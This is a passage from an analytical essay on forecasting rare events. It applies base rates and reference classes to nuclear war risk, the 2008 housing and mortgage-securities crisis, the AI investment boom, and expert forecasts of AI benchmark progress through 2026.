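Baum and colleagues later extended the approach to 14 scenarios. Six begin with a conventional war or a crisis that escalates, either deliberately or by mistake. In the other eight, a country wrongly believes that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons, because of a false alarm, an accident, a rogue officer or terrorists. The total rate is

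λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

where λ_T is the rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, λ_F is the rate of false beliefs that an attack has begun, and each P is the chance that a country responds with nuclear weapons. Baum and colleagues did not calculate λ. They thought it would take too much guesswork, because experts disagree about how close past incidents came to war.

### Whether near misses show danger or safety

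Patricia Lewis and co-authors argued in 2014 that many incidents had come close to nuclear war. Bruno Tertrais, looking at much the same history, argued in 2017 that none had since 1945. An optimist can say that every incident ended safely because people and equipment worked as they should, while a pessimist can say that some ended safely only by luck.

A forecaster can compare how often a given kind of incident would happen with good safeguards and with poor ones. In 1960, an American early-warning system detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. Officers worked out that the alarm was false, and even a sound system will sometimes raise false alarms if its equipment is sensitive. The Goldsboro accident is harder to reconcile with good safeguards. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. According to an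 official report quoted in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, a single low-voltage switch prevented a catastrophe.

Even so, an explosion at Goldsboro would have been an accident on American soil, and it could have led to war only if the United States had blamed another country. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed nuclear experts for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* and asked how an accidental explosion somewhere would change their forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe. About half would raise their forecasts, but the median expert would not change theirs. Roughly 15% of participants would lower their forecasts, some because the accident might frighten governments into taking more care.

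Sometimes even the facts are uncertain. During the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but the submarine was never close to firing. Hellman suggests that if the first account is right, there was around a 25% chance that the crew would have used the torpedo, since one of the two officers wanted to. That estimate depends on which witness one believes, and on treating the officers' disagreement almost like a coin toss.

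Hellman's best example of learning from near misses is the supersonic airliner Concorde. No passenger had died in a Concorde crash until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had already failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. An engineer could have estimated the danger beforehand by counting the punctures and using other aircraft to judge how often leaking fuel ignites.

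Nuclear war has no equivalent of the other aircraft. Hellman suggests using failures of deterrence before the nuclear age, such as the start of the First World War, and war games in which the players ended up in a nuclear exchange. But the leaders of 1914 did not expect their own capitals to be destroyed within the hour, and people playing a war game know that nobody will die. These cases may help identify ways a war could start, but they are weak evidence of how often leaders would use nuclear weapons.

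### The dispute over the long peace

If large wars have become rarer, estimates based on the record before 1945 overstate the risk. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that such wars have become rarer. Great powers had fought each other regularly for centuries and then largely stopped. He attributed this to trade, democracy, international institutions and a growing aversion to violence, and doubted that nuclear weapons deserved most of the credit.

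Cirillo and Taleb replied in a 2016 paper on violent conflict, with an argument like the one they later made about epidemics. Deaths in war also have a fat tail, so the average over several decades is an unreliable estimate of the true risk. The largest wars are also so far apart that seven decades without one need not mean that anything has changed. For example, there were two world wars in the 181 years from 1823 to 2003. If wars of that kind arrive at random at that constant rate, the chance of going 80 years without one is 41%.

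Aaron Clauset tested the idea more carefully in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). Clauset built models in which the frequency of wars and the distribution of their sizes never change, fitted them to the 95 wars, and compared simulated histories with the real one. Neither the long peace nor the violent period before it was unusual in the simulations. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

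This finding shows that the record is too short to tell whether the risk of war has changed. The risk could have fallen sharply in 1945 without the drop being detectable yet, although Clauset points out that the finding limits how large the drop can have been. The test also uses only the dates and sizes of wars. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset says that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need fewer years of data to detect a change. Pinker's argument relies on this sort of information, so Clauset's result leaves it unproven but doesn't refute it.

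The dispute also matters less for nuclear war than for war in general. Suppose nuclear weapons have made wars between great powers five times rarer but would make each one ten times deadlier. Wars would then be less frequent, but the expected number of deaths would have doubled. A forecaster can agree with Pinker about how often wars happen and still be more worried than a forecaster in 1900 was.

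### Records that only survivors can read

Baum and colleagues give another reason to distrust the record of decades without nuclear war, citing a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. If a nuclear war had wiped out humanity, nobody would be alive to look back on it, so people can only observe a history without such a war, however dangerous that history was. Ćirković and his co-authors called this effect the anthropic shadow, and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing.

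If 1,000 dangerous worlds each had a 50% chance of destroying themselves within 80 years, and 1,000 safe worlds each had a 1% chance, the survivors in both groups would look back after 80 years on the same peaceful record. That record may therefore seem to provide no evidence about which kind of world they live in.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against the claim of bias. One argument against it starts from the imaginary worlds, of which about 500 dangerous ones and 990 safe ones survive. A survivor who initially thought the two kinds equally likely should now put the chance of being in a safe world at about two in three. On this view, survival is ordinary evidence of safety, though not very strong. Someone who takes the existence of observers for granted before looking at any evidence would reject the calculation, and philosophers still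 disagree about who is right.

The survivorship argument hardly applies to most nuclear wars. If India and Pakistan had fought a nuclear war in 1999, or if the Soviet Union had used one weapon in 1962 and the fighting had stopped there, billions of people would have lived to record it. The absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 is therefore evidence about how likely limited wars are. Survivorship could distort estimates only for wars that would have left far fewer people to make them.

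### Forecasts by groups

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, forecasters had to estimate nuclear risk during a crisis. In March, Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who co-wrote the 14-scenario model, estimated a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill someone by 1 July. That was about ten times what Laplace's rule would give for so short a period. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* describes how the forecasting platform recruited a team of its professional forecasters to estimate that year's nuclear risks and explain their reasoning.

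In October 2022, Hellman compared the risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He wrote that the world had been pulling the trigger once every 15 years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and was now pulling it once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, the annual risk rises from 1.1% to 17%. Three years at the higher rate would give a 42% chance of disaster, so the absence of one by February 2025 is only mild evidence against his view.

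Williams and colleagues put these alarms in historical context by collecting earlier surveys alongside their own. In 2024, they asked 110 experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

| Who answered | Event | Median forecast | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
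| Security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Public, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 10% | 0.5% |

The 2005 figure comes from a survey by the American senator Richard Lugar. The ten years it covered passed without an attack, which had a four in five chance of happening if the forecast was right. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the survey's design inflated the answers. Most respondents also expected terrorists to carry out the attack, so the survey was largely about nuclear terrorism rather than nuclear war.

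The 2024 forecasts varied widely around their medians. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. People with higher forecasts pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the collapse of arms control. Those with lower forecasts cited the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 and the strength of deterrence, and some doubted that a nuclear war would kill 10 million people.

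Williams and colleagues also asked about possible cruxes. The median expert put the chance of fighting between Russia and the United States by 2030 at 5% and said it would roughly triple the risk of a catastrophe. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and said it would slightly more than double the risk. Neither a North Korean nuclear test nor an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first would change the median forecast.

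Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a deliberate nuclear strike by 2030, and a 1.3% chance of a launch caused by a mistaken belief that an attack was under way. If those rates continued, the chance of either event by 2045 would be about 8%. The median expert also said that a deliberate strike would multiply the chance of a catastrophe by four, from 5% to 20%, and that a mistaken launch would multiply it by three, to 15%. But an 8% chance of either event, with at most a 20% chance that it leads to a catastrophe, gives an overall chance of less than 2%, rather than 5%.

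The superforecasters' medians have the same problem. This may be partly because medians from separate questions need not be consistent, or because people expect more danger after 2030. But the experts' answers about the individual steps imply a risk much closer to the superforecasters' 1% than to the experts' own 5%. This suggests that part of the gap between the groups comes from how people combine the steps, which they could check without waiting until 2045.

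An article based on the survey reports the same medians of 5% and 1%. Harvard researchers discussed it at a seminar announced in Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. Other groups make forecasts over much shorter periods. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, the forecasting group Swift has broken the India–Pakistan and Israel–Iran conflicts into possible warning events and delivered forecasts within 12 hours. Forecasters can update such forecasts as a crisis develops, and they can soon check their accuracy because many of the warning events happen or fail to happen within days.

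## American house prices and the 2008 financial crisis

People forecasting American house prices in 2005 had several historical records to choose from, unlike forecasters of nuclear war, who have one short record. The national average had never fallen over a full year in American data going back to the early 1970s, but in data from many countries, large falls were fairly common and did lasting damage to banks. The choice mattered because lenders had lent heavily to subprime borrowers, whose credit histories kept them from getting an ordinary mortgage. Prices peaked in mid-2006 and then fell across the country. Borrowers defaulted in large numbers, and by the autumn of 2008 several of the world's largest financial firms had failed or needed rescuing.

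### The American record

*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) examines what analysts at five large banks wrote about subprime mortgages between 2004 and 2006. In December 2005, analysts at one bank called the risk of a national fall in house prices remote, because annual price growth had "never been negative in the United States going back to at least 1972". Prices had fallen in some regions, but only during deep regional recessions, and few economists expected a national recession soon. An analyst at another bank predicted that prices would "rust but not bust".

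The 33 years without a fall in house prices, from 1972 to 2004, are weaker evidence against a future fall than they sound. After such a run, Laplace's rule still gives about an 8% chance of at least one annual fall in the next three years. The record also leaves out the Depression of the 1930s. Analysts at a third bank pointed out that it is not adjusted for inflation, and that real house prices had fallen many times.

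The banks' analysts had counted the years in which American house prices fell. The hedge fund manager John Paulson used data from roughly the same decades but looked at how far prices had risen above their trend, and he reached the opposite conclusion. After inflation, prices had risen by 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000 and by more than 7% a year over the next five years. His firm calculated that they would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their old trend, and he made $15 billion by betting against subprime mortgages.

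The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, found more cases by counting booms in individual cities. Its *U.S. Home Prices* (2005) defined a boom as a rise of at least 30% in three years, after inflation, and a bust as a fall of at least 15% in five years, before inflation. Of the 54 booms before 1998, nine (17%) were followed by a bust within five years. After the other 45, prices rose by an average of 2% a year, slightly less than inflation.

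The number of busts depended heavily on the definition. Requiring a 30% fall in three years, after inflation, would have left only five busts since 1978, while requiring a 15% fall in five years, also after inflation, would have given 142. The FDIC's definition gave 21. The FDIC had a good reason to ignore inflation, because people owe their mortgages in dollars and get into trouble when a house is worth fewer dollars than the loan.

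Treating each city as a separate case was harder to justify. Most of the busts came in two episodes: one in oil-producing states after the oil price collapsed in the 1980s, and one in California and the Northeast in the early 1990s. In 2003, 33 cities were in a boom, the most in 25 years. The previous high was 24 cities in 1988, shortly before the second episode. If one cause was lifting prices in many cities, it could stop in all of them together, and a 17% chance of a bust in each city would be of little use for estimating the chance of a national fall.

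The FDIC recognised that its own record might be misleading, because subprime lending had grown by 25% a year from 1994 to 2003 and more people were borrowing nearly the full value of their homes. In an update that May, it reported that the number of booming cities had risen by 72% in a year.

### House prices in 14 countries

Thomas Helbling and Marco Terrones of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had already published a broader study in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2003). They found 20 house price busts, meaning falls of more than 14%, in 14 countries between 1970 and 2002, according to The Irish Times' *IMF warns that house boom may bust* (2003). That is about one bust per country every 20 years. *Bubble Redux*, an article in the American housebuilding magazine Builder, reports that the study also found that prices in a bust typically fell by 30% over four years, the economy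 lost 8% of its output, and 40% of housing booms ended in a bust.

Helbling warned that house prices in some countries had passed the threshold for a boom. According to the Sun Journal, IMF officials stressed that they were not calling the recent 27% rise in house prices a bubble that was bound to burst. The same article reported that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought American housing bubbles tend to stay local.

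Critics also told Builder that the study had overlooked conditions particular to the United States, such as immigration, low interest rates and a mortgage system that made homes easier to buy. These conditions might make American prices rise faster than prices elsewhere, but they are weaker reasons to think that prices could not fall, since interest rates can go up and lenders can become more cautious.

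### A "meltdown" with a 5% chance

An analyst who wanted to predict losses on mortgages had to judge how likely prices were to fall and what would happen if they did. Gerardi and colleagues separate these two judgments with a simple equation:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f is the number of foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The term df/dp measures how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and dp/dt measures how fast prices are changing.

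*Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* identifies Lehman Brothers as the bank whose analysts published five scenarios in August 2005 for a typical pool of that year's subprime mortgages. Lehman's bankruptcy three years later set off the worst phase of the crisis.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Predicted losses on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1–6% |
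| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 1–6% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 1–6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Lenders usually recovered about half of what they were owed on a foreclosed loan, so losses of 17.1% meant foreclosing on about a third of the loans. Over the next three years, prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. By late 2008, market prices implied losses of 17% to 22% on such loans. The analysts had understood well how falling prices would lead to losses, but they had given a 1 in 20 chance to the scenario closest to what happened.

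Analysts could estimate how a national fall in house prices would affect missed payments without having seen one, because price growth had varied widely between cities. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen by 88% since a group of borrowers took out their loans, and 2% of the borrowers were behind on their payments. In Greeley, Colorado, prices had risen by 6%, and 20% of borrowers were behind. One bank's analysts had plotted this relationship across cities. Anyone who extended their curve to a 20% fall in prices would have predicted that 35% of borrowers would be behind, close to the actual figure of 39%. But comparing cities could not show how likely prices were to fall in all of them at once.

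Gerardi and colleagues also tested what a statistical model could have predicted from data available at the end of 2004. They used records of homeowners in Massachusetts, where prices had dropped in the early 1990s, and gave the model the actual path of prices after 2004. With data from 2000 to 2004, the model predicted 63% of the foreclosures among people who bought homes with subprime loans in 2005. With data from 1990 to 2004, it predicted only about a third, even though only the longer record included a fall in prices. The main reason was that the longer record gave a different estimate of how risky subprime borrowers were, which fit the new kind of borrower less well.

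A wider record would have helped in estimating the chance of a fall. In the meltdown that Lehman's analysts considered, prices fell 5% a year for three years, a total of 14%, which is about the IMF's threshold for a bust. If busts happen once every 20 years on average, the chance of one starting within three years is also 14%, nearly three times the 5% chance the analysts gave their meltdown. If the United States was already in a boom, the IMF's figure for the chance of a bust was 40%. The comparison is rough, because the IMF adjusted prices for inflation and real falls are more common than falls in dollars, but it gives good reason to think that 5% was too low.

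Raising the chance of a meltdown to 40%, and lowering the other probabilities in proportion, would have changed the value of the investment. The average loss across the five scenarios would have risen from at most about 7%, using Lehman's probabilities, to between 8% and 11%.

Some analysts barely changed their minds as the evidence came in. One bank published regular updates on house prices. It titled its September 2007 update, published more than a year after the peak, "Near the bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation). The November update began with "UGLY!" and reported double-digit declines. By May 2008 the bank expected prices to fall another 15% within a year.

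### The same assumption in the credit ratings

Banks bundled thousands of mortgages together and sold claims on the payments as mortgage-backed securities. They divided each bundle into slices. The lowest slice took the first losses, and the highest lost money only after losses had wiped out the slices below it. Rating agencies graded the slices, from AAA for the safest down through BBB to lower grades for the riskiest.

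The agencies had an excellent record to rely on. Standard & Poor's had rated 4,826 BBB slices between 1978 and 2004, and only 1.2% had defaulted. For AAA slices, the figure was 0.07%. But this record, like the price record, came from decades without a national fall in house prices.

In September 2005, Standard & Poor's modelled a severe fall in house prices, of 30% over two years for half of the mortgages and 10% for the other half, which was close to what happened. It predicted losses of 5.8% and no downgrades of any slice rated BBB or higher. Analysts at one bank objected that their own model gave losses more than twice as large for the same scenario. The agency had therefore underestimated how much a fall in prices would increase losses, whereas most of the banks' analysts had been wrong about how house prices would change, but both believed the securities were safe.

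The assumption did the most harm through securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks made by bundling 90 to 100 low-rated slices of mortgage securities and dividing the bundle into new slices. The top slice was safe only if the low-rated slices did not fail together. Suppose a CDO contains 100 of them, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top slice loses money if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. If the slices all fail or all survive together, depending on whether house prices fall nationally, the chance is 5%.

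The analysts who assessed CDOs estimated how likely BBB slices were to fail together from past market data, in which large numbers had never failed at the same time. Rasmussen's critics had found the same kind of mistake in reactor models, where a shared cause could disable several safety systems. Investors eventually lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA slices of the original mortgage securities issued in 2006, but on about 90% of the AAA slices of CDOs made from those securities. Mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS reported that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB slices, while the bank held large investments in CDOs built from them.

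Calomiris (2008) argues that incentives were the main cause. In this account, asset managers knew that the rating agencies' assumptions were unrealistic but bought the securities anyway because their interests conflicted with their clients'. If so, a better base rate might have changed little. But many of the firms that knew these mortgages best kept large amounts of the risk, and executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of its funds that failed. The size of the insiders' losses suggests that many of them believed the optimistic forecasts, although incentives may explain why few people questioned those forecasts.

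### Rajan's warning

In August 2005, the same month as Lehman's scenarios, Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, warned central bankers at their annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that changes in finance might have made the world riskier. His argument was mechanism-based. Fund managers were paid more for high returns, so they had a reason to take risks that earned a little extra in most years and caused huge losses in a rare bad one. Low interest rates made this more tempting. Managers who feared falling behind their rivals also bought similar assets, so they would lose money at the same time.

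The argument next concerned banks, which had sold many of their loans but often kept the riskiest part. If the losses came, banks might doubt one another's ability to pay and stop lending to each other. That happened in August 2007, and on a larger scale after Lehman failed. Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, told the conference that he found the paper's premise slightly Luddite and largely misguided.

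Rajan thought the chance of a catastrophic meltdown had grown but was still small, which could mean 1% or 10%. He did not derive this warning from a count of past crises. He identified the danger better than Lehman's analysts had, but because he gave no number, nobody can check whether he gave it a better probability. His argument was strong because it explained why quiet years were poor evidence. The strategies he described would look safe until the rare event occurred.

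Analysts at one of the banks also described part of this mechanism that autumn. They wrote that downgrades of highly rated securities could be "disastrous" for investors who had to value their holdings at market prices, even if the securities never defaulted. Gerardi and colleagues say this was almost exactly what happened in the summer of 2007, but the warning was a brief passage in a report about other things.

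### Banking crises across countries and centuries

In January 2008, eight months before Lehman failed, *Is the 2007 U.S. Sub-Prime Financial Crisis So Different?* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2008) compared the United States with 18 earlier banking crises in industrialised countries since the Second World War. The rise in American house and share prices closely matched the average before those crises. In the five worst cases (Finland, Japan, Norway, Spain and Sweden), annual economic growth fell by more than 5 percentage points and was still well below its earlier trend three years later, according to a passage quoted in *Is the Current Financial Crisis So Different?* (Calculated Risk, 2008).

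This comparison could not show how likely a crisis was, because it left out countries where prices rose just as fast and no crisis followed. The class was better suited to predicting how bad the crisis would be once it had begun, and it did this well. The American economy had recovered quickly from most post-war recessions, but Reinhart and Rogoff (2012) point out in *This Time is Different, Again?* that five years after this one began, output per person was still below its starting level and unemployment was near 8%. Forecasters who used ordinary American recessions as their reference class would have been much too optimistic.

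In *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, Schularick and Taylor (2012) included years without crises as well as years with them. They collected data on money, credit and output in 14 countries from 1870 to 2008, nearly 2,000 country-years before subtracting gaps. They thought economists needed to look across more countries and further back in time because crises are so rare in any one country. They found that rapid credit growth was a powerful predictor of a crisis.

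The record starts in 1870, and the relationship between credit and crises may have changed since then. Schularick and Taylor found that in the second half of the twentieth century, credit grew much faster than output and central banks responded more forcefully to crises, but the economic cost of crises remained large. This suggests that the older cases were still relevant, although it doesn't show that credit growth of a given size carried the same risk in 1880 as in 2005.

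Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) used the pattern to calculate a base rate in *Predictable Financial Crises*. Their data covered 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, according to Advisor Perspectives (2022). They looked for three-year periods in which either business loans and share prices or household debt and house prices had grown rapidly together. After such a boom, a country had about a 40% chance of entering a financial crisis within three years, compared with about 7% when neither credit nor asset prices had grown unusually fast.

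About 60% of joint booms were therefore not followed by a crisis within three years, but acting on the warning could still be worthwhile. Suppose that restricting credit costs 1% of a year's output and halves the chance of a crisis that would cost 8%, the loss the IMF found after housing busts. After a joint boom, the policy prevents an average loss of 40% × ½ × 8%, or 1.6% of output, which is more than it costs. In normal times, it prevents an average loss of only 7% × ½ × 8%, or 0.28%.

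These studies make 2008 look more predictable than it was at the time. The first version of Schularick and Taylor's study dates from November 2009, and Greenwood and colleagues' 40% figure is based partly on the crises of 2007 and 2008. Many countries entered those crises together, so they are not independent cases. A forecaster in 2005 would have had fewer crises to count and might have found a weaker pattern.

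But the idea that credit booms lead to crises was available before 2008, along with some of the data. Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger had argued for it in the 1970s. In 2002, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, were studying credit and asset prices as warning signs. The IMF published its count of housing busts in 2003. Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) have since assembled a much larger reference class of 180 housing expansions in 68 countries from 1970 to 2023.

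### Railways, telecoms and AI

Economists now disagree about which past booms to compare with the AI investment boom. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that building data centres and their power supplies in the United States will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That is an average of 3.6% of national output a year, a larger share than the country spent on its canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms. The estimate assumes companies finish most of their planned projects.

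The size of the investment doesn't show how it will end. Railway building in the United States collapsed in 1873, when the failure of a bank that had financed a railway helped start a panic and a long depression. The telecoms boom ended in 2000 with a crash in share prices and many bankruptcies, but the American banking system survived it. WFDD's *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (2026) raises the comparison with railways. In *Is the AI bubble about to go “pop”*, Weldon (2026) uses a broader class of new technologies that attracted huge investment and ended in economic disaster, and thinks AI looks no different.

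*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) gives a base rate for the broad class. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required a large physical buildout, including British bicycle factories in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three-quarters of these booms ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Failed booms may be easier to find in historical sources than modest successes, which would make this rate too high.

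Warren and Gildea see a reason to treat AI differently. In past busts, companies built ahead of paying customers, while revenue from AI infrastructure currently covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. But they estimate that revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to over the next two years. That growth would multiply revenue by 2.7 in two years. If this would only just cover the costs, yearly costs must be set to rise to nearly four times their current level. So AI companies are also building ahead of paying customers, expecting demand to keep growing very fast.

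A bust in AI shares is also different from a banking crisis. The IMF's 2003 study found that share price busts cost about 4% of output and housing busts about twice as much, partly because banks had lent so much against property. In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and said that a bust was less likely to endanger the whole financial system because companies were not borrowing to invest.

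That argument has become weaker. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together invested over $400 billion in 2025, more than four times the roughly $97 billion they had invested five years earlier. Their investment was on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be the first time it surpassed the companies' combined cash flow from operations. More of the money now comes from outside lenders, often through separate companies that own a data centre and lease it to one of the technology firms. A technology firm can then appear to have little debt even when the data centre it uses carries a lot. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) says these arrangements mask real risk, and The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) argues that the damage will be greater the longer they continue.

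An AI data centre may also be worse collateral than a railway. About two-thirds of the cost of a large one is computing equipment, which newer chips can soon make obsolete. A lender who took over a bankrupt railway in the 1870s had track that could carry trains for decades.

If business credit and share prices both grow fast enough, the AI boom will belong in Greenwood and colleagues' reference class, in which the chance of a financial crisis is 40%. Heavy spending on AI is not enough to put it there, because the class depends on borrowing across the whole economy. Gildea's 75% is for busts in a particular industry, most of which need not bring down any banks. An economist could accept both figures and expect AI shares to crash without expecting another 2008. The disagreement is then mostly about who would bear the losses. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks this is becoming harder to see as the debt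 moves off the technology companies' balance sheets.

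## Forecasts of AI progress from 2022 to 2026

Researchers can already score many forecasts about AI technology, though not yet those about how the AI investment boom will end. They measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and new scores appear every few weeks. People who disagree about the pace of AI can therefore find out fairly quickly whose forecast was closer, unlike people who disagree about nuclear war.

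In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

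| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the olympiad outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. This figure is a likelihood ratio, the probability one group gave to what happened divided by the probability the other group gave to it. The ratios for the other three outcomes are between 2 and 3.5. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the evidence is much weaker than that because the outcomes were not independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved,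 so anyone who misjudged that would have gone wrong on every question.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

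Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule that the trend would continue. Accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100.

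### Why a trend is an outside view

Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, and their forecasts of AI results were the furthest off. But extrapolating a trend is also a way of using history, so we can't conclude from their errors that understanding how AI works leads to better forecasts than using history. Kokotajlo counted trend extrapolation among the methods that people loosely call the outside view, but it can also meet the strict definition, because the forecaster can list the cases. The forecaster treats each past year as a case and that year's improvement as the outcome, then predicts a similar improvement for next year, without needing a theory of AI.

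The same history can support two outside views. In 2022, a forecaster could count the years in which no AI had won olympiad gold, or measure how fast scores were rising. Bank analysts and Paulson had disagreed in the same way about American house prices.

The tournament's forecasters departed from the trends in what drives AI progress. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the research group Epoch AI put the growth in spending on training AI models at 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year slightly more than doubles spending, while 34% multiplies it by about ten. Both groups also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch AI did. A forecaster who expects growth to fall that far below its recent rate needs a reason, usually an inside view about what will slow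 it.

AI forecasters have drawn on at least four records. One is that new technologies such as electricity took decades to change the economy. Another is that confident promises about AI have often come true late or not at all. The other two are trends in benchmark scores, which rose steadily for years and have risen faster since 2024. Forecasters choose between these two trends by choosing a starting date, as they did for the prior on AI timelines. A later start leaves fewer data points, but they are more relevant if the speed-up lasts.

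*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023. Progress on the MATH benchmark fell in "the far right tail" of the predictions by both experts and superforecasters. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

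### A panel that fell behind within weeks

The institute launched a continuing survey in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its first three waves, on AI progress, scientific discovery and social effects. The survey repeatedly questions the same panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, so researchers can see how their forecasts change over time.

In the fourth wave, in late 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of that article pointed out that the sample of problems was small.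 GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15, and earlier models had solved three between them.

The panel also forecast time horizons. METR, a group that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey wave that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

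We can work out how fast the experts expected the horizon to grow. There were 8.4 months left in the year, so their median implies a doubling time of

8.4 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7 months

Earlier in April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had given a faster rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. At those rates, 1.5 hours grows to between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by December. Both forecasts assume exponential growth and differ only in the rate.

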